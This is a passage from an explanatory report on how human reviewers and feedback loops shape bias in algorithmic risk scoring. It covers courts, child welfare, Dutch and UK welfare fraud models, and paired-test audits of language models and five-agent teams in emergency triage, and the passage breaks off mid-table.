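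Among defendants with similarly high risk scores, Black defendants were about 3 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than white defendants. Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide change in racial disparities after courts began using the scores, though their data could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence length. Among the judges who responded most to the scores, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants'. Part of that rise came from the scores themselves and part from judges being more lenient towards high-scoring white defendants. Simulations suggested that full compliance with the tool might also have widened the racial gap, so following it more strictly was not an obvious remedy.

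### Child welfare staff who corrected a faulty score

Allegheny County introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016 to help hotline staff decide which reports of child neglect or maltreatment to investigate. The tool uses public records to predict whether a child will be removed from home or reported again, and scores each report from 1 to 20. A technical fault, discovered later, fed wrong values, often zeros, into the calculation. Most of the resulting scores were close to correct, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues used the fault to study how staff responded to mistaken scores, which would have been unethical to create on purpose.

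Staff paid attention to the tool. They investigated 71% of cases that scored high enough to require a supervisor's approval for dismissal, up from 58%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. But they did not rely on the tool alone. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They also investigated 57% of the cases the tool wrongly placed in the highest category, compared with 66% of all the cases it placed there.

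The visits that followed suggest that staff were right to investigate the underestimated cases. In the same band of scores, more than half of the investigated cases with underestimated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases. Staff had heard the call and could look up the records, so they may have reached their own view without realising that the score was wrong. They were worse at discounting scores that were too high. Except in the top band, overestimated cases did not stand out in the same way, so human review gave less protection to families whose scores were too high.

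The tool's effect on racial disparities depends on the comparison. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reported in 2022 that Allegheny's staff had reduced the tool's disparities, then repeated the analysis with corrected data from the county. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) gives these rates of investigation for cases where staff had a choice.

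| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

Staff using the tool had a much smaller gap than the tool would have had alone, but very little changed compared with the period before the tool. The county never let the tool decide alone, so the first row describes a hypothetical policy of investigating every child the tool rated high-risk. That policy would have meant many more investigations, and a stricter threshold would have produced a different gap. The rates also don't show how much of any gap reflects differences in the children's actual risk.

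In the original analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff using it, but with corrected data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was better. They also point out that staff were not trying to predict the outcomes used to measure accuracy, so judging them by those outcomes may be unfair.

### Why the results differ

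Part of the disagreement comes from what each study compares. Wilson and colleagues compare people using AI with people choosing alone, and find that biased recommendations cause harm. Stapleton and colleagues mainly compare people using the tool with the tool acting alone. By that standard, Wilson's participants also reduced severe bias, from 100% to 90% or less, though that would not count as a successful safeguard. Kentucky's judges did worse by both standards, since the racial gap was wider than before they had recommendations and wider than it would have been if they had always followed them.

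The reviewers also differed in what else they knew. Allegheny's staff could draw on the call and on the records behind the score, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived. The researchers deliberately gave Wilson's participants four candidates of similar quality, which left them little basis for rejecting a recommendation. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who started after the tool arrived would be as good at correcting it. Surati and colleagues found signs that recruiters, especially junior ones, were losing skills, so reviewers could become worse at correcting a tool as experienced staff leave.

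Human reviewers, even careful ones, are better placed to catch a technical fault than a small, consistent bias. If a score leaves out a family's long history, the reviewer can see that it conflicts with the file on the screen. But a model that slightly favours white applicants may never make a recommendation that looks wrong, and only a comparison across many applicants will reveal the bias.

Working conditions probably also matter. Earlier experiments cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that time pressure and complex tasks encourage people to rely too much on a tool, while having to justify a decision to others reduces automation bias. Wilson's participants had four minutes and did not have to justify their decisions. But judges in Kentucky also decided quickly and still departed from many recommendations, so haste alone does not make people follow a tool. The judges may have shown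 something closer to algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing that it can be wrong, or they may have had aims that the score left out. No study here varied these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

### Would people do better alone?

Taking the model away would leave people's own biases in place. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2004 field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan in which résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than identical ones with Black-sounding names. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' own experiment showed no significant racial preference when choosing alone, so that experiment may make unaided choice look fairer than it is in some workplaces. In the courts, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) attributes about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between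 white and Black defendants in New York City to the judges' decisions, not to differences in risk.

The best-known estimate of what a model could improve comes from a simulation of bail decisions that Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues published in 2018. Stevenson and Doleac report its main finding, that letting an algorithm choose whom to detain before trial could reduce crime by up to 24% without increasing the jail population. It could also lower racial disparities. This is a serious argument for using models, because a court that rejects a biased but useful tool may be leaving decisions to a judge who is more biased and less accurate.

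However, the simulation replaced the judge with the algorithm. Virginia's judges kept the final decision, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. They suggest that earlier research overestimated judges' mistakes, since a judge who spares a high-scoring 19-year-old may understand the risk and choose mercy anyway. This defence of judges is stronger for sentencing than for bail, where the only legal aims are to protect the public and ensure that defendants come to court. Stevenson and Doleac expect judges to be reluctant to jail young people in bail decisions too.

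A newer field trial offers better evidence on how people and a model work together. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly varied whether child welfare teams in an American county could consult a risk score when deciding which families to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 cases. Teams of about five discussed each report. When the score was available, they looked at it at least 73% of the time, and they were free to ignore it.

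Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall. The teams did not simply send more investigators to high-scoring children. Their written notes suggest that with the score, they didn't have to search through a family's history and could concentrate on the new allegation and what had changed. This may have helped them identify the children who would benefit from a visit, who are not necessarily those at greatest risk.

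The tool also reduced one racial disparity. Without it, teams investigated Black children much more often than others, even after Grimon and Mills accounted for risk factors. With it, teams investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children, and the researchers could not detect a resulting increase in harm. But only 4% of the children were Black, so the trial could have missed a real increase. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income halved, but these changes were not statistically significant.

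Grimon and Mills also estimate that teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone, partly because staff avoided some investigations of Hispanic and low-income children that the tool would have prompted. They could not test this directly because letting the algorithm decide was neither legal nor practical in the county.

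## How the cases chosen for checking shape later data

Once a reviewer settles a case, the finding goes into the organisation's records. The organisation may later use those records to train its next model or to argue that the present one works. When a model's output largely determines who is investigated, the records have a gap, because staff find problems only among the people they check.

*Closing the Loop* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) classifies feedback loops by the part of the pipeline that a decision changes. A decision can affect who applies in future, people's real circumstances, what the records show about them, or their later outcomes, as when a higher interest rate makes a loan harder to repay. It can also change the data used to train the next model, which is the loop that matters most in investigations. Pagan and colleagues find that loops can preserve, strengthen or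 reduce bias, so the existence of a loop doesn't establish that bias is growing.

### Problems turn up only where staff look

Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcome data that exist only for the cases an earlier decision let through. The invented firm had this problem because it learned how well only five of its 1,000 applicants performed. In an investigation system, the decision to check someone produces the label. Suppose a benefits agency checks two groups that make serious errors equally often.

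| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Claims with a serious error | 500 | 500 |
| Claims checked, chosen at random within the group | 400 | 1,000 |
| Errors found | 20 | 50 |
| Errors found per 1,000 claims | 2 | 5 |
| Errors found per 100 checks | 5 | 5 |

An official who divides the errors found by the number of claims will conclude that group B is 2.5 times as error-prone as group A. Dividing by the number of checks instead gives the correct rate. A model will reproduce the official's error if its developer labels every unchecked claim as correct, because the training data will then include 480 faulty claims from group A and 450 from group B that are labeled correct.

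Leaving out the unchecked claims works here only because staff chose which claims to check at random within each group. If they still checked group B at random but checked only suspicious-looking claims in group A, and found errors in 20% of those, a model trained on the checked claims would estimate group A's error rate at four times group B's. So selective labels can make either the heavily checked group or the lightly checked one look worse.

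### An urn model of police patrols

Predictive policing software directs patrols using past crime records. Pagan and colleagues cite a 2018 model of this software by Ensign and colleagues as an example of a feedback loop that alters the training data. The model represents the police records as an urn of balls in two colours, one for neighbourhood A and one for neighbourhood B.

Each morning the police draw a ball at random from an urn, put it back and patrol the neighbourhood its colour represents. If they find an incident, they add another ball of that colour. If they find nothing, they leave the urn as it was. They don't add a ball for the neighbourhood they didn't patrol, whatever happened there.

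Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding an incident in either neighbourhood, but the urn starts with six balls for A and four for B because of past policing. At those proportions, 1,000 patrols would visit A 600 times and B 400 times, and find 60 incidents in A and 40 in B. The new records have the same 60:40 split as the old ones, so they seem to confirm that A has more crime.

In a single run, early luck also matters, because each find makes another visit to the same place more likely. A's share of the records averages 60% over many long runs, but B ends up with the larger share in about a quarter of them. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely. Two identical neighbourhoods can therefore end up with very different records, and more data won't bring them back to an even split.

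When the true rates differ, the records exaggerate the difference. Let *p* be A's current share of the balls, and let *a* and *b* be the chances that a patrol finds an incident in A and in B. A's expected share of new records is

*pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*].

This equals *p* when *a* = *b*. When *a* is larger than *b*, it is always above *p*, so A's share of patrols keeps rising until A gets almost all of them, even though B still has incidents.

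The size of the difference determines how quickly this happens. Suppose the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, ignoring chance. If A's rate is twice B's, A will have 90% of the records by the time there are about 900, when an accurate share would be two-thirds. If A's rate is only 10% higher, A's share will take about 30,000 records to reach two-thirds. A small police force might never collect that many, so the bias in its starting records matters more than the eventual result.

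Ensign and colleagues propose giving less weight to finds from places the police already visit often. After finding an incident, the police draw a second ball and add the new record only if that ball is the other colour. With the 60:40 urn, they keep 40% of the 60 finds in A and 60% of the 40 finds in B, which is 24 from each. In general, A's share of the records added is *a*/(*a* + *b*), whatever the urn contained at the start, and the old imbalance fades as new balls accumulate.

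The correction works if patrols find incidents at each neighbourhood's true rate. If officers stop more people per patrol in neighbourhood A, the extra incidents they find will still look like a real difference after the correction.

Residents' reports also reduce the exaggeration, because they arrive from both neighbourhoods wherever the police go, but they don't remove it completely. Suppose A has twice B's rate, and a patrol finds as many incidents in a day as the residents of that neighbourhood report. If both found and reported incidents go into the urn, A's share will settle at about 73%, closer to the accurate 67% but still above it. Reports can also add bias if people in one neighbourhood are less willing to call the police.

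### Outcomes missing after several stages

Selective labels are harder to correct for when cases drop out at more than one stage. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (Sadhuka, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of breast cancer, where a doctor's examination may lead to a mammogram and then a biopsy. Only the biopsy shows whether the patient has cancer. If doctors refer one group less readily at the first stage, a model trained on biopsy results will have little data on that group and may underestimate its risk.

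Their method estimates the decisions and the outcomes together. In their main application, emergency department doctors send patients home, admit them to hospital or send them to intensive care. The method assumes that a doctor estimates each patient's risk of death from recorded facts and from unrecorded signs, such as slurred speech. The doctor sends the patient home if the estimated risk is below one threshold, and to intensive care if it is above a higher one. New information in hospital can change the estimate.

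Under these assumptions, a doctor sends a patient home only when the patient's risk looks lower than the first threshold, so the decision is evidence about risk. The method then estimates the thresholds and the effects of factors such as age and blood pressure that best fit both the doctors' decisions and the deaths in the records.

In 1,000 simulations with known answers, the method's estimates of the effect of each patient characteristic had an average error of 0.06. An ordinary regression using only patients with known outcomes had an error of 0.21. Counting every missing outcome as a survival increased the error to 0.51. The test favoured the method because the simulated patients followed its assumptions.

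Sadhuka and colleagues then analysed about 425,000 emergency visits to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk of death needed for hospital admission | 0.43% | 0.32% |
| Estimated risk of death needed for intensive care | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| Share admitted to hospital | 46% | 52% |
| Share admitted to intensive care | 5.7% | 8.0% |
| Deaths among hospital patients | 0.5% | 0.6% |
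| Deaths among intensive care patients | 13.1% | 12.4% |

The estimates suggest that women had to be at higher risk than men to get the same care. The intensive care death rates fit this, because a group held to a stricter threshold should be sicker on arrival. The death rates among hospital patients are slight evidence against it, so the conclusion about that stage depends more on the method's assumptions.

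The differences are statistically significant but small, and Sadhuka and colleagues caution that they don't show bias among doctors. Women may have arrived more often when the hospital was full, for example, or had illnesses that the data left out. The researchers also could not check the predictions for patients who went home, because the data don't record whether those patients later died.

### Visa applications sorted by nationality

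From 2015 the UK Home Office used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications green, amber or red, based partly on nationality. Applicants whose nationality was on a secret government list automatically got a red rating. Staff scrutinised red applications more closely and were more likely to refuse them.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants challenged the tool in court and argued that it created a loop. Past refusals and immigration breaches could put a nationality on the list, the red rating made further refusals more likely, and those refusals helped keep the nationality on the list. Home Office officials replied that the tool only allocated work and that a person decided every application. They withdrew the tool in August 2020, before the court ruled, and said they did not accept the allegations.

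The loop is inferred from the design, but the argument for it is strong because nationality directly affected the rating, and refusals by nationality affected the list. Red applications would have been refused more often even if the ratings had no influence on staff, provided that the list picked out riskier applications. Measuring the loop would have required giving similar applications different ratings and comparing the decisions.

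### Two Dutch welfare models

Rotterdam used a model from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. People with high risk scores could face an investigation into their finances and private lives. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the model and published the group's findings with *WIRED* in 2023. The model had 315 inputs, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' impressions of a person. The journalists found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch raised a person's score.

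The city treated a high score as a reason to investigate, not as proof of fraud. It suspended the model in 2021 after its audit office warned that the results could be biased. The developers had trained the model on 12,707 past investigations, so any habit of investigating some kinds of people more readily could have passed into the scores. The journalists' tests show which characteristics raised a score, but not how much of the effect came from earlier choices about whom to investigate.

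Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model for choosing which new welfare applications to investigate. Its 15 inputs did not include sex or nationality. City officials hoped it would lead to fewer unnecessary investigations and less bias than caseworkers' own choices. According to a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, the first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The developers reweighted the training data, and the difference on stored cases largely disappeared.

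When the city tried the corrected model on real applications in 2023, the bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding cases worth investigating, and the city ended the project. Staff had already chosen the stored cases for investigation, while the pilot covered people who had just applied, which may explain why the correction did not carry over. The city never retrained the model on its own flags, so Smart Check is evidence about selective labels, not about a feedback loop that grows over time.

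### The UK's model for benefit advances

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) still uses a model of this kind. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance if they need money before their first payment. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. Until the pandemic, every claimant had to meet a caseworker before getting an advance. DWP began using the model in 2021–22, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, an account of a National Audit Office report.

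The official transparency record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the inputs only as "claim characteristics", and DWP withholds most other details to avoid helping fraudsters. The model's target comes from the outcomes of past advances. In a redacted data protection assessment, DWP said it had trained the model on older claims that a fraud investigator had already judged. A partly legible passage indicates that DWP would use later outcomes to refine the model.

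Under the same assessment, DWP would keep the training data for no more than 14 months. If the department has followed that rule, retraining the model today will use only data from a period when it was already choosing many of the cases for review. DWP's data protection officers advised it to check that bias "has not developed over time".

A member of staff reviews each flagged request and approves or declines it before any money goes out. The reviewer doesn't see a score or know that the model flagged the case, which should reduce the deference that experiments have found. A refusal doesn't automatically end the person's Universal Credit claim, and they can ask for another advance. The median delay for flagged requests that staff approve is one day.

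#### What DWP measured

The first two columns of figures below come from *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's fairness assessment for 2024–25. They compare each group with a reference group, so 2.00 means twice as likely. The last column is the product of the first two, which gives the relative number of refusals after a flag for the same number of requests scored.

| Group | Reference group | Flagged | Refused once flagged | Flagged and refused |
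|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.38 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| Aged 66 or over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 11.33 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.20 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

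The figure of 49 is the most striking but the least reliable, because people aged 66 or over made up only 0.1% of the data and can claim Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances. The result for those aged 55 to 65 is better evidence of a problem. The model flagged them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but staff were much less likely to refuse them once flagged.

The last column shows how a loop could develop. People aged 55 to 65 have 1.6 times as many recorded refusals per request as the reference group, although each check on them is less likely to lead to a refusal. If DWP trained its next model on those totals and treated unflagged requests as honest, the model would rate older claimants as higher risk. DWP withholds its description of the training data, so outsiders can't tell whether it trains its models this way.

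The result for non-UK nationals is harder to interpret. They were more than twice as likely as UK nationals to be flagged, and about equally likely to be refused afterwards. This could mean that the model correctly found more fraud among their requests, or that it flagged them more often even though their fraud rate was no higher. The invented agency produced the same pattern from two groups with identical error rates: it checked one group 2.5 times as often as the other and found errors in 5% of checks on both. Only the results of random checks, broken down by nationality, could distinguish between the two explanations.

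#### DWP's defence

DWP concludes that there are "minimal concerns of discrimination", mainly because a person makes every decision and an honest claimant loses little time. It also argues that some disparity is expected because fraudsters lie about their circumstances, and a false claim can resemble honest ones from a particular group. Checking every request instead would put all claimants through extra steps.

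The department regards a disparity as reassuring when the group with more flags also has more refusals per flag. By that test, the results for couples were good, because they had both fewer flags and fewer refusals per flag than single claimants (both ratios were below 1). But the lower refusal rate means a larger share of the flags on couples were mistakes. Suppose the model flags 5% of single claimants and staff refuse 40% of those. Then 30 in every 1,000 single claimants are flagged and later approved. At DWP's ratios, the figure for couples would be about 38 in 1,000, even though the model flags couples less often.

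DWP acknowledged that the results for some age groups and for non-UK nationals were inconsistent, and promised to retrain the model. An earlier internal analysis had found similar differences. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, and that DWP had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment".

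Age is the only protected characteristic in the published assessment. Too few flagged claimants had answered the optional questions about characteristics such as race and disability for DWP to use the replies. Amnesty International told MPs that the department may have created "algorithmic systems that are untestable for discrimination", according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. Without usable answers, DWP has no direct evidence of whether the model discriminates by race.

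The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which oversees the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into the treatment of foreign nationals and closed the matter in August 2026. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) says that classified information from DWP assured the IMA that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. This answers whether DWP copied the Home Office's approach. It doesn't explain the ratio of 2.27, because other inputs can act as proxies for nationality, and it doesn't show whether the extra flags were justified.

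#### How much fraud the model finds

DWP also sends staff a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, partly so that reviewers don't assume every referral is suspicious. It combines these "in equal proportions" with a random sample of high-risk requests and finds that fraud is 2.9 times as common among requests the model flagged as in the combined sample. If the sample contained equal numbers of high-risk and low-risk requests, and DWP counted them equally, the ratio could be at most 2. So DWP presumably samples the same fraction of each group, which makes the combined sample resemble requests in general.

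On that reading, a model that flagged 5% of requests would catch about 15% of the fraud that reviewers could recognise. The other 85% would be among requests it had rated low-risk, so a record built only from the model's flags would leave it out. The 5% is only an illustration, because DWP doesn't publish the share it flags.

The random sample is the best protection against a loop in any of these four systems, but it seems to have a limited purpose. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to MPs, the department's most senior official wrote that DWP had no "formal random enquiry programme" to measure how many requests for advances were fraudulent. DWP infers the amount of fraud from wider statistics and put it between zero and £60 million for 2024–25. The fairness assessment gives the random sample's result only as an overall figure, with no breakdown by age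 or nationality.

Schofield also reported that staff had rejected about 7,000 requests flagged by the model over three years, directly saving less than £5 million. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that the model scored almost a million requests a year. At that rate, staff rejected roughly one in 400 scored requests after a flag. Schofield argued that DWP's controls as a whole had indirectly prevented far more fraud, citing a fall in estimated losses since 2020. DWP introduced other controls over the same period, so the fall doesn't show how much the model contributed.

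#### Wider use

DWP has piloted similar models for claims involving self-employment, savings, housing and people who live together. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the department was testing a model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, and that staff made all the decisions.

A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, and what the results were by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and it gave no figures. That is consistent with using a model to choose requests for staff to approve or decline. Whether a check counts as an investigation or a review makes little difference to the feedback loop, because either can produce a finding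 that goes into the next model's training data.

### Random checks and other ways to break the loop

An agency that knows each person's chance of being checked, *q*, can correct for unequal checking by counting each error it finds 1/*q* times. In the first table, staff checked 4% of group A and 10% of group B, so each error found in group A counts as 25 and each one in group B as 10. The estimates are 20 × 25 = 500 and 50 × 10 = 500, both correct. The second draw from the urn works on the same principle.

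But weighting can't help with people who had no chance of being checked. An agency that checks only cases above a threshold has no findings to weight from cases below it. It has to either check some low-scoring cases at random or rely on assumptions like those Sadhuka and colleagues make about doctors.

It takes a fairly large number of random checks to reveal a difference between groups. If the true error rate is 5%, 200 random checks in a group will typically give an estimate between 2% and 8%. With 2,000 checks, the range narrows to between 4% and 6%, but about 1,900 of the people checked will have done nothing wrong. Checking that many people is easier to defend for a benefit advance, where an honest claimant usually loses a day, than for an investigation like Rotterdam's. Employers face a similar choice when they decide whether to interview some low-scoring applicants.

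Random selection also doesn't correct the reviewer's judgement. DWP counts a flag as correct when the reviewer refuses the advance, so a reviewer who is too suspicious of young claimants will make the flags on them look more accurate. Hiding the score doesn't prevent this, because the reviewer can still see the claimant's details. A second reviewer could decide a sample of the same cases without knowing the first decision, which would show how often the two disagree and whether they do so more about some groups.

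An agency could measure a loop directly by running successive versions of its model on one fixed set of old cases. If a group's scores rose with each retraining while random checks showed no rise in the group's error rate, the loop would be the likely cause. No operator of these four systems has published such a comparison.

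## Language models and teams of AI agents in emergency triage

The models described so far turn a fixed list of inputs into a score. A language model can work from free text, so it can assign an urgency level directly from a patient's notes. Researchers have tested this in emergency triage, where a nurse decides how soon each arriving patient needs to be seen. They have also begun to test teams of AI agents. Each team is a small decision pipeline in which several copies of a language model assess the patient or do separate parts of the job before the team reaches one decision.

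Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five levels. Patients at level 1 need immediate life-saving treatment. Level 2 is for high-risk patients, such as those who are newly confused or in severe pain. For stable patients, the level depends on how many resources, such as blood tests or a scan, they will probably need. Those who need two or more get level 3, those who need one get level 4, and those who need none get level 5. The levels work like the priority classes in a queue.

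### How a language model assigns a level

The researchers turn the patient's record into a short description, or vignette, with details such as age, sex, main complaint, vital signs, medical history and medicines. They add a prompt in which they instruct the model to act as a triage nurse or emergency doctor, usually define the five triage levels, and request a level number. The model generates that number as it generates any other text, from patterns it learned in training. It has no short list of weights to inspect, so an auditor changes a detail and runs the model again to see whether the answer changes. Other researchers have used this method, called a paired test, with CVs.

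Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, found that language models performed better than conventional models when data were missing or patients were unlike those in the training data. But language models agree only moderately with nurses. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, tested five models, which chose the same level as the nurse in 35% to 44% of cases and came within one level in more than 80%. The models rarely assigned level 1. Gemini-3-Flash assigned it to 1.6% of patients in the sample, while nurses had assigned it to 16.8%.

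A vignette also leaves out much of what a nurse notices, such as how the patient looks, breathes and walks. Young and Matthews therefore describe their work as a test of assigning levels from text, which is not the same as triage.

### Swapping the patient's sex

Young and Matthews gave the models 9,346 pairs of vignettes from real visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The two versions in each pair had identical clinical details but differed in the patient's sex and first name. In the table, a ratio above 1 means that the female version got the less urgent level more often than the male version.

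| Model | Pairs with different levels | Female-to-male ratio | Different levels when told to ignore demographics | Different levels with name, age and sex removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 48.9% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.3% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 34.3% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 38.1% | 4.8% |

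The share of changed answers is a poor measure of bias, as the last column shows. With the name, age and sex removed, the two versions in each pair should be identical, yet DeepSeek-V3.1 gave them different levels in 11.9% of pairs and Nemotron-3-Super in 63.5%. Those differences must be mostly random. Young and Matthews measured randomness directly only for Gemini-3-Flash, which changed its answer on 0.4% of vignettes when they ran it twice.

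The direction of the changes is better evidence of bias than their frequency. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the less urgent level to the female version in about 8.2% of pairs and to the male version in 3.8%, a net disadvantage of 4.4 percentage points for women. Removing the patient's identity made the two rates equal. Nemotron-3-Super changed its answers far more often, but its net disadvantage was only about 1.8 points, and it was for men.

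Telling the models to ignore demographics had little effect on DeepSeek-V3.1 and made two others much less consistent. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced all five models' agreement with nurses.

A model can also learn a disparity from nurses' decisions. In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to reproduce triage decisions from a hospital in Bordeaux, then swapped the sex in each record. The female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to get a less urgent level. When they repeated the work on the Boston records, the difference was 2.2 points. The gap disappeared when they retrained the model on records without signs of sex. They treat the result as a sign of possible bias in the recorded decisions, because the model had no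 access to what the nurses saw at the bedside.

### Stigmatising details in the record

In October 2026 Philip Jarrett and colleagues published *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization* in *npj Digital Medicine*. The study used patients whose later condition was known, so it could show when a change in the model's answer was for the worse. Most paired tests show only that the answer changed.

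According to *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), a news release from UT Southwestern, the medical centre's researchers took records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess and paired patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival. They asked three open-source language models which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate and should go first. All three models did well above chance when the records were neutral. The researchers then added details about, for example, mental health, drug use or earlier emergency visits.

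In *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, Alexander (2026) describes a study that made 221,556 comparisons of two patients, using 18 kinds of added detail. Describing the patient who later deteriorated as a frequent visitor switched the model's choice to the other patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and adding a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. Results varied widely between models. Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

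Stigmatising wording was more harmful than neutral wording in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But some phrases differed in more than tone. One comparison set "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" against "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", which describes a different medical situation with its own risks, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of stigma. The harmful changes still matter because the model lowered the priority of the patient who got worse.

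### Details that stand in for race or poverty

In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) tested 32 details that might act as proxies, including insurance, housing and how the patient reached the hospital. Each had a favourable and an unfavourable version. Zhang added them one at a time to 220 Boston records and asked GPT-4o-mini for an Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level. For three-quarters of the details, the two versions led to significantly different average levels. Some details moved the level in the same direction whether the wording was favourable or not, so mentioning the subject at all affected the answer.

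The study's clearest route to racial bias is arrival by ambulance, which GPT-4o-mini treated as a sign of more serious illness. In the hospital's records, White patients were more likely than Black patients at the same ESI level to have come by ambulance. Suppose 40% of White patients and 30% of equally ill Black patients arrive that way, and mentioning the ambulance moves one in ten of them to a more urgent level. The model would then move up 4% of White patients and 3% of Black patients without using race. Zhang did not measure this effect across real patients.

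A triage model may be right to use some of these details. Ambulance arrival carries some information about severity, and one of Zhang's unfavourable descriptions mentioned a hospital discharge within the past two weeks, which a nurse might reasonably take into account. A change in the triage level shows that the model used a detail, but someone with clinical knowledge has to decide whether it should have.

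Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) removed some of this ambiguity in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* by listing in the prompt the details that must not affect the triage level. They tested ten open models on children's emergency records, adding one detail at a time. Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, still changed its answer in 16% of cases. Further training on triage examples reduced this to 5.3%. Larger models and models built for medicine were not consistently more stable.

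That study compared records that had an added line with records that had none, so part of the change may come from adding any line at all. The extra training used levels that nurses had assigned, so a stable model could still be unfair if it consistently reproduced a bias in those levels.

### How five agents reach one decision

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether a team of agents corrects one model's racial bias, as a second doctor can correct the first doctor's mistakes. They used 120 real cases from the Boston hospital and wrote versions that differed only in a race label, so that "a 47-year-old male" became "a 47-year-old White male" or "a 47-year-old Black male".

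Each team had five copies of the same model. Each agent first read the case alone and gave an ESI level and decisions on tests, scans, admission, pain relief and mental health referral. Over two rounds of discussion, each agent then read some of the others' decisions and could revise its own. Finally, a separate instance of the model, acting as the senior doctor, read the case and all five agents' latest decisions and gave the team's final answer.

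The researchers tried four communication patterns. In a shared pool, every agent read the other four. In a ring, each read its two neighbours. In a chain, each read only the agent before it. In a hub pattern, one agent read all the others, and the others read only that agent. They tested five models with each pattern and ran each of the 20 combinations three times on every case.

#### What happened to the racial gap

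The next table gives the results by model. The gap is the average difference in ESI level between the White and Black versions, and a positive number means more urgent care for the Black version. The first-answer figures use the median of the five agents' answers, and both gap columns average over the four patterns.

| Model | First answers that differed | More urgent for Black version | More urgent for White version | Gap in first answers | Gap in final decisions |
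|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 7.3% | 80 | 25 | 0.038 | 0.050 |
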